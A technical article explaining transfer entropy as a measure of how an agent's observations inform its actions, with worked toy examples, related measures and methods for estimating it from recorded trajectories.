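# Transfer entropy from an agent's observations to its actions, and its use in explaining behaviour

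## Agents, trajectories and the meaning of transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how much the past of one time series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past reveals. For an agent, it bears on which of its recorded observations its actions were responding to, a question that biologists face with animals and engineers face with trained software. Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, compute transfer entropy from the tracks of swimming bacteria, crawling worms and walking flies, and for a simulated agent that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning, a method in which rewards shape the agent's choices. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *TERC*, use it to select the variables that a reinforcement learning agent needs.

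### The agent and its record

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each action the agent could take next. This function is the agent's policy, and it may be deterministic or partly random. An observation at one time step usually has several components, such as a position, a speed and a sensor reading. Each component counts as one observed variable, or input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls the components of a state its features.

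A trajectory is the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs and actions. Its statistics depend on both the policy and the environment. In *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) build the probability of a trajectory step by step, multiplying the probability that the policy picks each action by the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. An analyst who has only the trajectory therefore learns how the policy behaves only in the situations that occurred.

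At each step, a toy agent sees a signal, S, which is 0 or 1 according to a fresh toss of a fair coin. With probability 0.9 it copies the signal as its action, A; otherwise it does the opposite. If the signals are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the actions might be 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, differing at the third step. Anyone who knows the policy knows that the action responds to the signal, but the task is to measure that response from the record of signals and actions.

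### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For the action it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The unit is the bit, and the value equals the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to store one action. The copying agent picks 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so H(A) = 1 bit.

This figure alone does not show whether the agent responds to the signal, since an agent that ignored the signal and tossed its own coin would also have an entropy of 1 bit. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) applies the same formula to the logged actions of AI agents, where high entropy may likewise indicate either useful exploration or indecision.

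What separates the copier from the coin-tosser is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the signal. This is the conditional entropy,

H(A|S) = −Σ p(s, a) log₂ p(a|s).

Whichever signal appears, the copier matches it with probability 0.9 and departs from it with probability 0.1, which gives

H(A|S) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

For the coin-tosser the conditional entropy stays at 1 bit. The drop from one entropy to the other is the mutual information,

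I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

So the signal accounts for a little over half of the uncertainty about the copier's action. The other 0.469 bits come from the agent's own randomness, which no further observation could remove in this set-up. The number of bits is not proportional to how often the agent copies the signal. An agent that copied it 75% of the time would yield only 0.189 bits, and one that copied it half the time would yield none.

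An equivalent formula compares probabilities directly:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [ p(a|s) / p(a) ].

When the copier matches the signal, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 and its logarithm is 0.848. When it doesn't, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 and its logarithm is −2.322. The average of the two logarithms, weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.531.

One more quantity completes the set. Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about a second when a third, Z, is already known:

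I(S; A | Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z, S).

*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) describes it as what we gain from learning one variable when we already know the other. It is zero exactly when S and A are independent given Z.

### Schreiber's definition

Mutual information has two problems as a measure of what an agent responds to. It is symmetric, with I(S; A) = I(A; S), so it cannot distinguish an action that follows a signal from a signal that follows an action. It also counts any regularity that the two series share, whatever its origin. Before transfer entropy, the usual fix was to add a delay and measure the mutual information between the current signal and the action one step later. This makes the measure somewhat directional, but it still counts shared regularities of any origin.

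Suppose an agent alternates between stepping left and stepping right, whatever it observes, in a room where a lamp happens to blink on and off at the same pace. The lamp's state predicts the agent's next step perfectly, so the delayed mutual information between them is one bit. But the agent's previous step predicts the next one just as well, so the lamp adds no information once that step is known.

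The remedy in Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, is to take the target's own past as known. Schreiber begins with the hypothesis of no influence, under which the last few values of the source make no difference to the probability of the target's next value, once one has the target's own last few values. Transfer entropy is the average number of extra bits that a person would spend on encoding each new value of the target by wrongly relying on that hypothesis. With the signal as source and the action as target,

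T(S→A) = Σ p(aₙ₊₁, aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, sₙ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(aₙ₊₁ | aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, sₙ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(aₙ₊₁ | aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) ].

Here aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k actions up to step n, and sₙ⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l signals. The expression looks heavier than it is. As Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, show, it is a difference of two conditional entropies, and so a conditional mutual information:

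T(S→A) = H(Aₙ₊₁ | Aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Aₙ₊₁ | Aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, Sₙ⁽ˡ⁾) = I(Sₙ⁽ˡ⁾; Aₙ₊₁ | Aₙ⁽ᵏ⁾).

Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about the next action given past actions, minus the uncertainty that remains when past signals are also known.

The blinking lamp's past actions determine its next one, so the first entropy and the transfer entropy are both zero. For the copying agent, suppose the steps are numbered so that the action that copies a signal is the next action after it. Earlier actions copied earlier coin tosses, which are independent of the present toss, so they leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the signal reduces this to 0.469 bits, so T(S→A) = 0.531 bits, the same as the mutual information. The two are equal because the signals are independent. Tanaka and colleagues note the corresponding special case of their formula, in which no history is included and transfer entropy from state to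 action reduces to the mutual information between the two.

Swapping the source and target can change the transfer entropy. The next signal is a new coin toss, so its uncertainty is 1 bit given past signals, and still 1 bit given both past signals and past actions. T(A→S) is therefore zero, whereas the mutual information between a signal and its copy is 0.531 bits in either order.

Schreiber tested the measure on a chain of 100 simple equations, each coupled only to its neighbour on one side, so influence could travel only one way. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. Around a strength of 0.18, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, much like the agent and the lamp. In that pattern, the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit and the transfer entropy was zero.

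Taking the target's past as known removes shared regularities, but Williams and Beer point out that it also adds influence that depends on the target's current state, which delayed mutual information misses. One of their examples can be restated for an agent that repeats its last action when the signal is 0 and switches when it is 1. The signal alone gives no information about the next action, so the mutual information is zero. But the signal and the last action together determine the next action, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

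The effect can matter in real recordings. Schreiber compared the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. The delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions. He noted that both signals could have been responding to a common trigger. When Williams and Beer split the transfer entropy in the same data, the part that does not depend on the target's state was consistent with zero in both directions. On their analysis, the two measures had measured entirely separate things.

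### Granger causality and directed information

Transfer entropy is closely related to Granger causality, an older measure from econometrics. Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one signal causes another if the first signal's past improves prediction of the second, and Clive Granger made this a testable definition. The standard version fits two linear regressions, one predicting the target from its own past and the other also using the source's past. Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the first regression's error variance divided by the second's. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved that when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, this logarithm is twice the transfer entropy in nats. In bits, transfer entropy is then half the base-2 logarithm of the variance ratio, as restated in *Correlation-induced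 suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026). For example, if including an input halves the variance of the prediction error, the transfer entropy from that input is half a bit.

Linear regression and transfer entropy can disagree when the variables are not Gaussian. Amblard and Michel give the example of a target that responds to the square of a source distributed symmetrically around zero, where a linear regression finds no relation. The copying agent is also not Gaussian. Knowing the signal reduces the variance of its action to 36% of the original, from which the Gaussian formula gives 0.737 bits, well above the true 0.531. For agents with a few discrete actions, regression can therefore underestimate or overestimate transfer entropy.

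Directed information comes from communication engineering. James Massey defined it in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko, for channels in which the receiver's output feeds back to the sender. An agent and its environment form a loop of just this kind. Over a record of n steps it is

I(Sⁿ→Aⁿ) = Σ I(Sⁱ; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹), summed over i = 1, …, n,

where Sⁱ means all signals up to and including step i. It differs from Schreiber's measure in reaching back to the start of the record, in adding up over steps, and in counting the source's value at the same step as the target's. Amblard and Michel show that directed information is the sum of a transfer entropy term, for the source's past, and a term for exchange within the same step. They also show that the total mutual information between two records splits into transfer entropy one way, transfer entropy the other way, and the same-step exchange. None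 of it goes missing.

Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity, its capacity to be influenced by what it observes, as a generalised form of directed information from its observations to its actions. Plasticity is positive in a given environment if and only if observations lower the uncertainty about an action at some time step. An agent has no plasticity if it always outputs the same action, or if its actions depend only on its own past actions, like those of the agent that stepped left and right beside the lamp. The same quantity in the opposite direction, from actions to observations, measures empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces how that definition developed.

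Under this definition, plasticity is zero for every agent in a fully deterministic environment, even an agent that reacts to everything it sees. The agent's past actions determine each observation, so the observations add no information beyond what the record of actions already contains.

### What kind of explanation this gives

In the terms of Saulières's survey, transfer entropy is a model-agnostic method, meaning that it treats the agent as a black box and works from its observed behaviour. It needs no access to a neural network's weights or an animal's neurons, and it most resembles methods that rank the features of a state by their importance to a decision. It measures how much the input mattered to the actions, in bits per step, averaged over the whole record. It does not explain why the agent turned left on one particular occasion, nor does it describe the agent's rule. An agent that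 did the opposite of the signal 90% of the time would get the same 0.531 bits as the copier. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls transfer entropy a measure of "directed predictive dependence", which is more cautious than the common term information "flow", a word that some researchers dispute. Barnett and colleagues say that only perturbing the system can settle unambiguously whether the input physically drives the action. The average also depends on both the policy and the environment. Suppose the copying agent keeps its policy but the signal, still independent from step to step, is now 1 in 99% of cases. The agent is exactly as responsive as before, but the signal varies so little that the transfer entropy falls from 0.531 bits to about 0.025.

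## Defining the measure for observed variables and actions

Schreiber's formula leaves several choices to the analyst: which observation to pair with which action, how many past actions to condition on, and whether to condition on the agent's other inputs too. Each choice can change the result when the observed variable changes slowly, as a temperature or a position does. Some of these choices seem not to matter in examples that use coin tosses, because each toss is independent of the one before.

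Suppose the copying agent's signal now keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step and switches otherwise. The agent still copies the current signal 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The signal is still 1 half the time, so the mutual information between a signal and the action that copies it stays at 0.531 bits.

### Pairing observations with actions

Sₜ is the signal at step t, and Aₜ is the action that copies it. Simulators usually log both in the same row. Schreiber's formula predicts the target's next value from source values up to the present one, so an analyst who applies it directly to these rows will pair Aₜ with Sₜ₋₁ and omit Sₜ, the signal the agent copied. In their work on control, Tanaka and colleagues include the current state in the source.

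To see how much this matters, start with the uncertainty that remains once one knows the last action. Three events can make an action differ from the one before: an error in the last copy, a switch of the signal, or an error in the present copy. Each has probability 0.1, and the two actions agree if none or exactly two of them happen, which is 75.6% of the time. That leaves H(Aₜ | Aₜ₋₁) = 0.802 bits. Knowing the current signal as well reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits. Knowing the previous signal instead, which the action matches 82% of the time, reduces it only to 0.680 bits. Therefore

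T(Sₜ→Aₜ) = 0.802 − 0.469 = 0.333 bits,

T(Sₜ₋₁→Aₜ) = 0.802 − 0.680 = 0.122 bits.

The second figure is above zero here only because the previous signal predicts the current one well. If the signals were independent, the figure would be zero, even though the agent would still copy nine in ten of them.

When the software computes each action from the observation in the same row, same-row pairing is correct. However, conditional mutual information is symmetric within a row, so the analyst can no longer tell from the value which variable came first and has to know that from how the agent works. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) use this symmetry in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*. They reward a simulated agent with a same-row measure of information passing from environment to agent, and calculate it in reverse, as the amount of information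 the agent's next action gives about its next state.

The analyst may not know an animal's reaction time. Chen and colleagues pair the sensory state at one sample with the behaviour at the next, and divide the transfer entropy by the time between samples. This gives a rate in bits per second, the same unit for bacteria filmed 20 times a second and worms filmed 2.8 times a second.

A longer or uncertain delay calls for a search. Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, shift the source by different amounts, compute the transfer entropy at each shift and take the largest. They prove that the peak falls at the true delay, provided that the target's immediately preceding state stays among the known variables at every shift. Applied to the copying agent, the search gives these values:

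| Signal paired with Aₜ | Transfer entropy, given Aₜ₋₁ |
|---|---|
| Next signal, Sₜ₊₁ | 0.172 bits |
| Current signal, Sₜ | 0.333 bits |
| Previous signal, Sₜ₋₁ | 0.122 bits |
| Signal before that, Sₜ₋₂ | 0.050 bits |

The highest value is in the correct row. The value for the next signal is also well above zero, even though the agent has not seen that signal when it acts. A positive value at one shift is therefore no evidence that the shift is correct.

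Some earlier versions of the search moved the known action back along with the source. At two steps back, they would take Aₜ₋₂ as known instead of Aₜ₋₁, and the figure would rise from 0.050 to 0.074 bits because the older action predicts the present one less well, leaving more for the signal to explain. The theorem also assumes that both systems can be observed directly. Wibral and colleagues could not prove it for noisy recordings, though they expect it to hold in many such cases.

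*Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* reports that transfer entropy values from recordings of a ferret's brain varied strongly with the assumed delay. Some studies subtract the transfer entropy in one direction from that in the other to find which dominates. The sign of that difference may mean nothing unless they use a separate delay for each direction.

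### The same policy in different environments

Changing how long the signal persists, with the agent's rule left alone, gives the following:

| Probability that the signal keeps its value | Mutual information, Sₜ and Aₜ | Transfer entropy from Sₜ | Transfer entropy from Sₜ₋₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.333 bits | 0.122 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.531 bits | 0.225 bits | 0.200 bits |

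As the signal becomes more persistent, the transfer entropy from the current signal falls, because the last action already provides more information about that signal. The transfer entropy from the previous signal rises. Someone comparing two agents in two environments could easily mistake a difference between the environments for a difference between the policies.

The dependence is explicit in a formula that Chen and colleagues derive for a simplified bacterium. The bacterium either runs straight or tumbles into a new direction, and it tumbles at rate γ_up when running towards an attractant and at rate γ_down when running away. With γ̄ for its average tumbling rate while running, the transfer entropy per unit of time is

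π_up γ_up log(γ_up/γ̄) + π_down γ_down log(γ_down/γ̄).

The two tumbling rates are the bacterium's policy, but π_up and π_down, the fractions of time it spends running in each direction, depend partly on how quickly its surroundings turn a good heading into a bad one.

### How many past actions to take as known

In the persistent environment, taking the last action as known lowers the signal's share from 0.531 to 0.333 bits. The missing 0.198 bits are the mutual information between one action and the next. Lizier, Flecker and Williams (2013), in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification*, call this quantity active information storage, and show that storage and transfer add up to the total:

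I(Aₜ; Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ) = 0.198 + 0.333 = 0.531 bits.

The word "storage" can mislead here, because the copying agent has no memory. Its successive actions resemble each other because the signal persists, so any storage is in the environment.

Transfer entropy subtracts what the agent's past actions already predict about its next action. Without this subtraction, an agent that steps left and right beside a blinking lamp, regardless of the lamp, would appear to respond to it. However, an agent that copies the lamp without error also gets a transfer entropy of zero. The two agents leave identical trajectories, so nothing computed from the record could distinguish them. Transfer entropy is conservative here and attributes no influence to the lamp in either case.

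Which treatment is better depends on the question. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) uses mutual information for existing correlations between a system and its environment, and transfer entropy for information that the system acquires as the two interact. By the same distinction, 0.531 bits describes how closely the copying agent's actions track the signal, and 0.333 bits describes how much each signal adds to a forecast of the next action.

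Conditioning on one past action may not be enough. For the copying agent, the transfer entropy from the current signal is 0.333 bits with one past action known, 0.306 with two and 0.299 with three. Conditioning on the complete history could not bring it below 0.294. The value keeps falling because an observer who sees only the actions has to infer the signal from them, and each additional action helps a little. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) explains that predicting the target from its own past alone generally requires averaging over the source's hidden past. The action series can therefore have a very long memory even when the signal depends only on its own last value and the agent's action depends only on the signal.

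Tanaka and colleagues prove that conditioning on more past actions never raises the value if the policy depends only on the current state and at most the last n actions, and the analyst already conditions on at least those n. The second entropy in the formula then stays fixed, because it is already conditioned on everything the policy uses, while the first entropy cannot grow. They also show that, for such a policy, adding older states to the source does not change the value. For the copying agent, the current and previous signals together yield the same 0.333 bits as the current signal alone.

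Conditioning on too few past actions can also hide a response. For the agent that repeats or switches its last action according to an independent signal, leaving out that action lowers the transfer entropy from 1 bit to zero.

Lizier and colleagues recommend, in principle, letting the known history grow without limit, unless the distant past makes no difference. This is generally infeasible with real recordings because it requires estimating probabilities for every possible past, and Chen and colleagues use a single step. The one-step value is an upper bound on the full-history value. In their model, the one-step and full-history flows from sensing to action were of similar size throughout the range they examined. The two flows differed by less than 10% when the sensory signal changed quickly and the agent responded to it only weakly. The one-step value is similarly close for the copying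 agent, at most 13% too high, and using two past actions brings the excess under 4%.

### Whether to take the other inputs as known

Suppose the agent can also see a dial, which it ignores. At each step the dial shows the current signal correctly with probability 0.9, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's. The transfer entropy from the dial to the action is still 0.172 bits, because the dial and the action both depend on the signal.

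Schreiber's advice for a known common driver is to add it to the variables taken as known. The result is conditional transfer entropy,

T(X→A | O) = H(Aₜ | Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) − H(Aₜ | Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Xₜ),

where X is the input of interest and O stands for the others. For the dial, with the signal known, this is exactly zero. Lizier and colleagues call the version without other inputs the apparent transfer entropy, and the version that includes every other causal source the complete transfer entropy.

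The complete version removes the dial's false credit, which is a strong argument for using it to explain behaviour. But it also lowers the signal's transfer entropy from 0.333 bits to 0.161 bits, because the dial supplies much of the same information, even though the agent depends on the signal as much as before. If the dial were an exact duplicate of the signal, both would score zero. Adding known variables can also raise a value, when two inputs are informative only together. A conditional value is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the variables the analyst treated as known.

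That list may include the input's own previous value. The same-row measure that Magrans de Abril and Kanai use takes both the previous state and the previous action as known. For the copying agent without the dial, this gives 0.211 bits, the part of the response that depends on what is new in the signal. Adding the 0.122 bits available from the previous signal gives the full 0.333 bits.

### The leave-one-out score

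One published measure carries the name transfer entropy but leaves out the action's past: the score behind the selection rule TERC, the Transfer Entropy Redundancy Criterion. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the standard definition of transfer entropy, but the score they then define for each variable is

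Φ = H(A | all inputs but one) − H(A | all inputs).

A variable passes if its score is above zero. Past actions appear in neither term, unless the analyst has listed them among the inputs.

The two measures have an exact relation when the policy is memoryless, meaning that it picks each action from the current inputs alone. Using X and O as before,

Φ = H(Aₜ | Oₜ) − H(Aₜ | Oₜ, Xₜ),

T(X→A | O) = H(Aₜ | Oₜ, Aₜ₋₁) − H(Aₜ | Oₜ, Xₜ, Aₜ₋₁).

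Once one knows all the current inputs, the last action reveals nothing more about what a memoryless policy will do. The final terms of the two lines are therefore equal, and they cancel on subtraction:

Φ − T(X→A | O) = H(Aₜ | Oₜ) − H(Aₜ | Oₜ, Aₜ₋₁) = I(Aₜ; Aₜ₋₁ | Oₜ).

The leave-one-out score equals the conditional transfer entropy plus the information that the last action provides about the present one, given the other inputs. This added term is never negative. With the dial in view, the signal's leave-one-out score is 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits and its conditional transfer entropy is 0.161 bits, a gap of 0.050 bits. Without the dial there are no other inputs, so the gap is the full 0.198 bits of mutual information between successive actions.

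The relation fails for agents whose actions depend on their own past actions. The agent that repeats or switches its previous action according to an independent signal has a leave-one-out score of zero for that signal but a transfer entropy of 1 bit.

So the leave-one-out score is a conditional mutual information, I(X; A | O), that borrows the name of transfer entropy.

For TERC's purpose, leaving out past actions is defensible, and arguably better, because the aim is to find the variables that a policy needs as inputs, and a memoryless policy has no access to its past actions. For the agent that copies a blinking lamp without error, transfer entropy from the lamp is zero, so a rule based on transfer entropy would discard the only input the agent uses. The leave-one-out score for the lamp is 1 bit. However, readers may mistake a positive score for evidence that the input helps to predict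 actions beyond what earlier actions already predict, which is the usual meaning of transfer entropy.

### Scoring single decisions

All the figures so far are averages over a record. Local transfer entropy is the same quantity before averaging, for one step with particular values:

t(s→a) = log₂ [ p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, sₜ) / p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ].

*Information flow and entropy production on Bayesian networks* (2015) calls it stochastic transfer entropy. Suppose the copying agent's last action was 0. From that alone, the next action will be 0 with probability 0.756 and 1 with probability 0.244. Four things can then happen:

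| Signal | Action | How often, after a last action of 0 | Local transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.8% | +0.25 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 16.2% | +1.88 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 8.2% | −1.29 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8% | −2.92 bits |

In the second row, for instance, the agent picks 1 with probability 0.9 given the signal, so its value is log₂(0.9/0.244) = 1.88 bits. Weighting the four values by their frequencies gives the average of 0.333 bits.

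A negative value means that knowing the signal made the action that occurred seem less likely. When the signal is 1 and the agent picks 0, someone who knew the signal would have given that action a probability of 0.1, and someone who knew only the last action would have given it 0.756. Lizier and colleagues say that the source "misinforms" the observer about the target at such a step. The average can't be negative, because such steps are never frequent enough to outweigh the rest.

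Local values show the steps at which knowing the input changed the prediction of the action. They do not show when the agent was paying attention to the signal, since the copying agent follows one rule throughout. Its negative scores are its random errors. Copying a 0 after a 0 scores only +0.25 because the previous action already made it likely, while copying a 1 after a 0 scores +1.88 because the previous action made it unlikely. If the signals were independent, every correct copy would score +0.85.

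Lizier and colleagues measured local transfer entropy in cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by one fixed rule according to their neighbours' states. Some of these automata produce gliders, small patterns that travel along the row. At a glider, local transfer entropy is typically strongly positive when measured in the direction of travel and negative when measured across the glider's path. The positive result appears only when the analyst conditions on a long stretch of each cell's own past.

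### Agents with memory

Suppose an agent with memory outputs 1 whenever the persistent signal has just switched and 0 otherwise. Neither the current signal nor the previous one alone gives any information about this action, since a switch is equally likely to be from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The transfer entropy from each is zero, whether or not the last action is known. The transfer entropy from the two together is 0.469 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the action.

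A search over single delays would miss this agent's response. The source has to include past observations going back at least as far as the agent's memory, or as far as the part of it that affects the action. Lizier and colleagues recommend including several past values of the source when more than one of them influences the target, or when the observations hide an underlying process that influences it. Chen and colleagues' method does not explicitly represent what the navigator remembers, but they suggest adding hidden memory states as an extension. With a software agent, one can often record the memory itself and treat it as another input, but the analysis then covers what the agent does with its memory, and no longer how the observations got there.

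### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy causes no difficulty if the agent has a few discrete actions and acts in distinct steps, because transfer entropy can't exceed the entropy of the action. An agent that copied the persistent signal without error would have a transfer entropy of 0.469 bits, conditioned on its last action.

With continuous actions, however, the measured transfer entropy can grow without limit as the bins get narrower. Suppose the signal is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent sets a throttle to exactly that number. An analyst who divides the throttle's range into 10 equal bins gets log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, since the signal determines which bin the action will fall into. With 100 bins the result is 6.6 bits, and with 1,000 it is 10.0, so it depends more on the bin width than on the agent. Schreiber's original paper notes that transfer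 entropy normally converges to a finite value that doesn't depend on the bins as they shrink, but diverges under deterministic coupling. The leave-one-out score also diverges for the throttle.

In continuous time, transfer entropy can be infinite even with only two discrete actions. In the formula for the simplified bacterium, the transfer entropy per unit of time grows with the logarithm of γ_down. It therefore grows without limit as γ_down increases and the bacterium comes closer to tumbling the instant it heads the wrong way. Chen and colleagues say that no such case arises in their animal data, because real behaviour varies too much.

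Like plasticity, transfer entropy is zero when past actions already determine every observation, even if the controller is fully deterministic. The same controller can therefore have zero transfer entropy in one environment and infinite transfer entropy in another.

Schreiber suggests two remedies, fixing the bin width and reporting it, or reporting transfer entropy as a function of bin width. Adding random noise to the actions also makes the value finite, but the value then depends largely on the noise level. If signal and noise are both Gaussian and the signals are independent, transfer entropy is 3.3 bits when the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, and 6.6 bits when it has a hundredth. Two deterministic controllers can therefore be compared only at the same resolution or noise level.

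*Open or Closed?* (2018) proposes replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence in transfer entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it can be infinite when the first allows outcomes that the second rules out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and never exceeds 1 bit, so a measure built on it stays finite for the throttle. But this measure is not a difference between two entropies, so it does not in general divide into parts as the copying agent's 0.333 bits divided into 0.122 and 0.211.

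## Estimating it from recorded trajectories and testing it against chance

The transfer entropy values so far for the copying agent use probabilities fixed in advance. An analyst with a recording has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of steps. The simplest method overestimates transfer entropy on average, so inputs that the agent ignores appear to carry information.

The procedure has five steps: record trajectories while the policy stays fixed, choose how to represent inputs and actions, choose an estimator, correct its bias, and compare the result with what chance alone would give.

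### Recording and representing the data

The analyst keeps a software agent's policy fixed by running a saved copy of the agent with learning switched off. They pair each action only with observations and earlier actions from the same episode, because the end of one episode does not lead into the start of the next.

In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis trained agents 100 times with identical settings but different random seeds. They used Q-learning, which learns the expected reward of each action in each situation. The mutual information between observation and action ranged from 0.000 to 0.918 bits across runs. It was above 0.6 bits in 66 runs and below 0.3 bits in 16, so a value from one run describes that run's policy but is weak evidence about the learning method.

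Reporting the entropy of the actions also helps. Papadopoulos and Psannis evolved another set of agents that ended up cooperating in only 0.3% of rounds. These agents' actions had an entropy of 0.030 bits, so no input could carry more information than that about them, whatever rule the agents followed.

Discrete actions need no preparation. For continuous inputs, the analyst can sort the values into bins or use an estimator that works on the raw numbers. Bins can be very coarse, as when Chen and colleagues reduce animal tracks to two behavioural states. Finer bins preserve more detail but leave fewer steps in each bin.

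### Counting in bins

Suppose the copying agent runs for 1,000 steps in the environment where the signal usually persists. In a typical record, the last action is 0 and the signal is 0 on 410 steps, and the agent picks 0 on 369 of these, or 90%. If we ignore the signal, the last action is 0 on 500 steps, and the agent picks 0 again on 378 of them, or 75.6%. Each of the 369 steps therefore contributes log₂(0.9/0.756) = 0.25 bits. Doing the same for all eight combinations of last action, signal and action, and averaging over the steps, gives the plug-in estimate:

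T = (1/N) Σ n(a, a′, s) log₂ { [n(a, a′, s)/n(a′, s)] / [n(a, a′)/n(a′)] }.

Here n is the number of steps with the given values, a′ is the last action and N is the total number of steps.

The estimate depends on where the bin edges fall. *A simple test for causality in complex systems* (2020) deals with this by averaging over two bin sizes. It also reports roughly equivalent results from two grid-based estimators and a nearest-neighbour one. However, its test statistic is a difference between sums of transfer entropies, so errors common to both sums cancel. The estimators could therefore agree on this statistic but still give different numbers of bits for a single input.

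### Why counting overstates

If an agent has 5 actions and ignores an input sorted into 50 bins, the last action and the input together divide a record of 10,000 steps into 250 groups of about 40 steps. If the 5 actions are equally common, each should occur 8 times in a group, but by chance one will occur 5 times and another 11. The plug-in estimate counts this unevenness as predictive information from the input.

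Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, derives the size of the effect for two unrelated series with the same number of possible values. The derivation extends easily to different numbers. An entropy estimated from counts is too low by about (cells − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where the cells are the possible combinations of values. Transfer entropy is made of four such entropies:

T = H(a, a′) + H(a′, s) − H(a′) − H(a, a′, s).

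The last has by far the most cells and enters with a minus sign, so its shortfall raises the total. Adding up the four errors gives

bias ≈ (action values − 1)(input values − 1)(past-action values) / (2N ln 2) bits.

For the agent above this is 4 × 49 × 5 / 13,863 = 0.07 bits. Bringing it below 0.01 bits would take about 71,000 steps.

The bias differs between inputs. In the same record, an irrelevant on-off sensor would appear to carry only 0.001 bits. Ranking inputs by their raw scores therefore favours those with more bins.

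Conditioning on more variables increases the bias. Conditioning on two past actions raises it to 0.35 bits for the 50-bin input. For one past action and a second 50-bin input, the formula gives a bias of 3.5 bits, which exceeds the 2.32 bits possible with five actions. The approximation fails here because the table has 62,500 cells for 10,000 steps. This limits both the conditional transfer entropy and the leave-one-out score.

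The Miller–Madow correction adds (cells − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy to offset its underestimation, counting only the cells that occur in the record. It works well when most cells hold several steps, as they do for agents with a few actions and coarse inputs, but not when most of the table is empty.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published a method in 2004 that estimates mutual information from continuous data without bins. Its extension to transfer entropy treats each time step as a point whose coordinates are the action, the last action and the input. The analyst finds the distance from that point to its k-th nearest neighbour, often with k = 4, and then counts how many other steps lie within that distance when some of the coordinates are ignored. The estimate, in natural units, is

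T = ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n(a′) + 1) − ψ(n(a, a′) + 1) − ψ(n(a′, s) + 1)],

where n(a′) is the number of steps with a similar last action, n(a, a′) the number with a similar action and last action, and so on. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The expression is therefore roughly the logarithm of k/n(a′, s) divided by n(a, a′)/n(a′), which is the same comparison that counting makes. The neighbourhoods simply adapt to the data, shrinking where steps are dense and growing where they are sparse.

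The method needs continuous values, since repeated values put many steps at distance zero from one another. It also needs far more data as the number of coordinates grows. Papadopoulos and Psannis say it becomes unreliable well before 20 dimensions, and that the practical maximum is often nearer ten. Even with three dimensions, they consider 1,500 steps close to its limit.

### Neural estimators

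MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, appeared in 2018. It trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs of values and low scores to pairs formed by shuffling. The mutual information is at least

(average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs),

so training pushes this lower bound upwards. For transfer entropy, the analyst estimates the information that the last action and input together carry about the action, and subtracts the information from the last action alone. The difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, and it can come out negative. A theorem by McAllester and Stratos also implies that estimates of this kind may need exponentially large datasets when the true value is high.

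*ITENE* (2019) adapted the approach to intrinsic transfer entropy, a related quantity that leaves out information the source carries only in combination with the target's past. The agent that repeats or switches its last action according to the signal would have zero intrinsic transfer entropy, although its ordinary transfer entropy is 1 bit.

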